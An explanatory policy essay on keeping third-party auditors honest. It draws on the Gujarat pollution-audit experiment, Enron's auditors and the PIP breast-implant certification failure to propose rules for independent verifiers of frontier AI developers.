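Suppose a verifier has four clients, each paying $1 million a year and probably staying for five years. A harsh report makes a client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, which costs the verifier $2 million in expected income. A lenient report costs nothing unless someone finds out, in which case the verifier loses its approval and all $20 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost of leniency is $1 million, so the verifier earns more by being lenient. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $4 million, and the verifier earns more by being honest.

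This pressure can affect even honest auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

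Competition can add to the problem, because a verifier known to be lenient will attract clients from stricter ones. As in a regulatory market, the threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if someone discovers it.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 many of the state's dirtiest plants have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to include qualified engineers and scientists, be recertified every two years and audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

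The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. For most plants, that was less than the measurements would have cost, so presumably at least some auditors were making up numbers.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of measuring and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

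Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, but re-measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

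Some audit firms worked at the same time for plants that had hired them and for plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The board punished those plants most severely. It usually threatened to close a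 plant or cut off its power when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They introduced the changes together, so they could not establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who re-measured the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

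A second experiment doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a preliminary analysis in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Officials cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, with an estimated reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations. Chance could explain the difference between this estimate and the one for private audits, so the comparison is weak evidence that private auditors work better than public inspectors. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits did little because an inspection was still several steps from any punishment.

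### Which parts could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge every large developer a compulsory fee and pay the verifiers itself. The companies would still bear the cost, but they could not withhold the money from a strict verifier. AVERI estimates that an audit at its second assurance level costs about $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited.

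A flat fee would work less well for AI verifiers than for Gujarat's auditors, who took the same few measurements at every plant. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed about $400,000 in API credits to get through the material they had to read. Verifiers on a fixed sum would earn more by reading less. The body that paid them could approve extra spending when a finding required it.

A second team could check some findings by re-measuring them. If a verifier had read 30,000 agent runs to check whether agents stayed within their authorised scope, the second team could re-read 6,000 of them. But a judgement that a safety case is convincing has no true value to measure. Two competent teams might disagree about it, and a bonus for accuracy would only reward the first team for guessing what the second would conclude.

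Random checks also deter less when there are few audits. A Gujarat auditor with ten plants made 30 visits a year. If each visit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the auditor had about a 1 in 800 chance of getting through the year without a recheck. At the same rate, a verifier that wrote one yearly report on each of two AI developers would have a 64% chance. The overseer would therefore have to recheck part of every AI audit.

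Random assignment requires several eligible auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. But suppose only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one has just hired several of the developer's engineers while another advises it on security. Those conflicts of interest leave only one auditor, so everyone knows the assignment in advance.

Gujarat also had published pollution limits, and in the year before the experiment its board had disconnected the power or water of about 10% of the plants. Frontier AI has no comparable limits, and a bad audit in Illinois carries no penalty of its own. More truthful reports would better inform the public, but they might not change developers' behavior as much as they changed the behavior of the dirtiest plants.

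### Enron's accounts and PIP's implants

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, including consulting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

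Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its members, and compulsory fees fund it. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor.

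The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows that a certifier can miss a fraud even without large consulting fees. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. Under European law, manufacturers of such devices choose and pay a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has approved to certify products. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

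TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of an implant, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

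TÜV Rheinland mainly certified PIP's design documents and quality system. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's written procedure for monitoring agents without testing the monitor. PIP's invoices would have shown that it was buying the wrong silicone, and records of computing use could similarly reveal a training run missing from a developer's list. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of devices like PIP's at least once every five years.

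### Rules for keeping verifiers honest

A rotation rule makes a company change its auditor after a set number of years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of one after Enron, but Congress required only that the partner in charge of an audit change every five years. The European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, but auditors still falsified reports because each plant could pick a lenient successor. Rotation is also expensive when an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields might need assignments longer than a year. Three-year assignments, with the old and new teams working together for the last few months, would be a reasonable start for AI, as long as the developer did not choose the new team.

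Banning auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit creates a problem in AI, because the best evaluators are often the people developers most want to consult. Goodfire, for example, helps OpenAI monitor training and improve its models. It could continue to do this, but it should not audit the monitors it helped build. A verifier that finds a flaw could still tell the developer how to fix it, provided another team tests the repair.

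Shares are a bigger problem, because people who used to work for OpenAI or Anthropic may own stock worth millions of dollars, and a severe audit could reduce its value. A strict rule would make them sell before joining a verifier, which is difficult while a company's shares are not publicly traded. Congress could let them hand the shares to an independent trustee for a time, but they would still know what they owned. The simplest rule is to keep them off audits of that company until they have sold.

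Assigning verifiers centrally addresses the conflict of interest most directly. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The developer would need the right to object to a particular verifier, for example because its staff had recently left a competitor. A public official would have to rule on each objection, or the developer could keep objecting until it got the verifier it wanted.

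The threat of lawsuits gives auditors another reason to be careful. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in the PIP case, 11 years after the fraud came to light. But a verifier that earned $1 million from an audit could not pay for a small part of a $50 billion disaster. Unlimited liability would probably drive small nonprofits out of the work and leave it to large firms with good lawyers. A fixed cap on liability, with no protection for an auditor who lied or ignored obvious warnings, would keep some of the incentive to be careful.

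Public registers, such as the one California will open, let customers check that an auditor exists and has met certain conditions. They would be more useful if they also showed how often rechecks had contradicted the auditor's findings. In a related study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Publishing recheck results would help good verifiers earn such a reputation, though with only a few audits a year it would take a long time to tell skill from luck.

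### Too few people

Most of these rules reduce the number of people who may do the work, and there are already too few. If ten developers each needed six assessors, the number METR has at Anthropic, the field would need 60. If each needed 30, it would need 300.

Many of the people who could verify developers' work come from the developers, as AISI's staff did, or could go to work for one. Their experience helps them know where to look, but it also gives them reasons to protect former colleagues and please future employers. Sarbanes-Oxley makes certain auditors wait a year before they take a senior finance job with a client. A similar rule for AI would be harder on verifiers, because a year away from the frontier can make much of their knowledge out of date. The body that pays the verifiers could compensate them for that year, which would cost less than training replacements.

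Accountants could do some of the work, such as confirming that a company's list of incidents was complete or that the right manager had approved a release, which would free the evaluators to study the models. Desai also worries that costly audits could shut out smaller developers, which would be another reason to save the scarce experts for the companies that pose the greatest risks.

A shortage of verifiers also makes them harder to discipline. After Andersen's collapse only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators had good reason to avoid losing another. If the United States had three approved AI verifiers and withdrew approval from one, a third of the audits might have no one to do them. Verifiers would know this, so an overseer would need milder penalties it could use early, such as fines, a bad grade on the public register, or a ban on new clients until the verifier had improved.

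### Who would oversee them

Illinois will not license its auditors, and the Accord assigns nobody to check them. The PCAOB is the obvious model for a federal overseer, since it can inspect an audit firm's files without the client's permission. But it has had failures. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after people it had hired from the PCAOB helped it obtain the confidential list of planned inspections. An AI overseer would draw its inspectors from an even smaller group, so it should wait until the last moment to choose which audits to recheck and tell as few people as possible.

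Inspecting the verifiers is also not enough on its own. After studying how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, RAND listed four things an enforcement system needs: capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. An overseer can provide a way to verify compliance, but it cannot judge whether an auditor was too lenient if no one has agreed on what the developer should have done.

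*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If he does, the government would need to make the largest developers join and pay, and put people from outside those companies in charge of approving auditors. Otherwise, developers would choose the people who approve their auditors, creating a conflict of interest similar to the one that corrupted Gujarat's reports.
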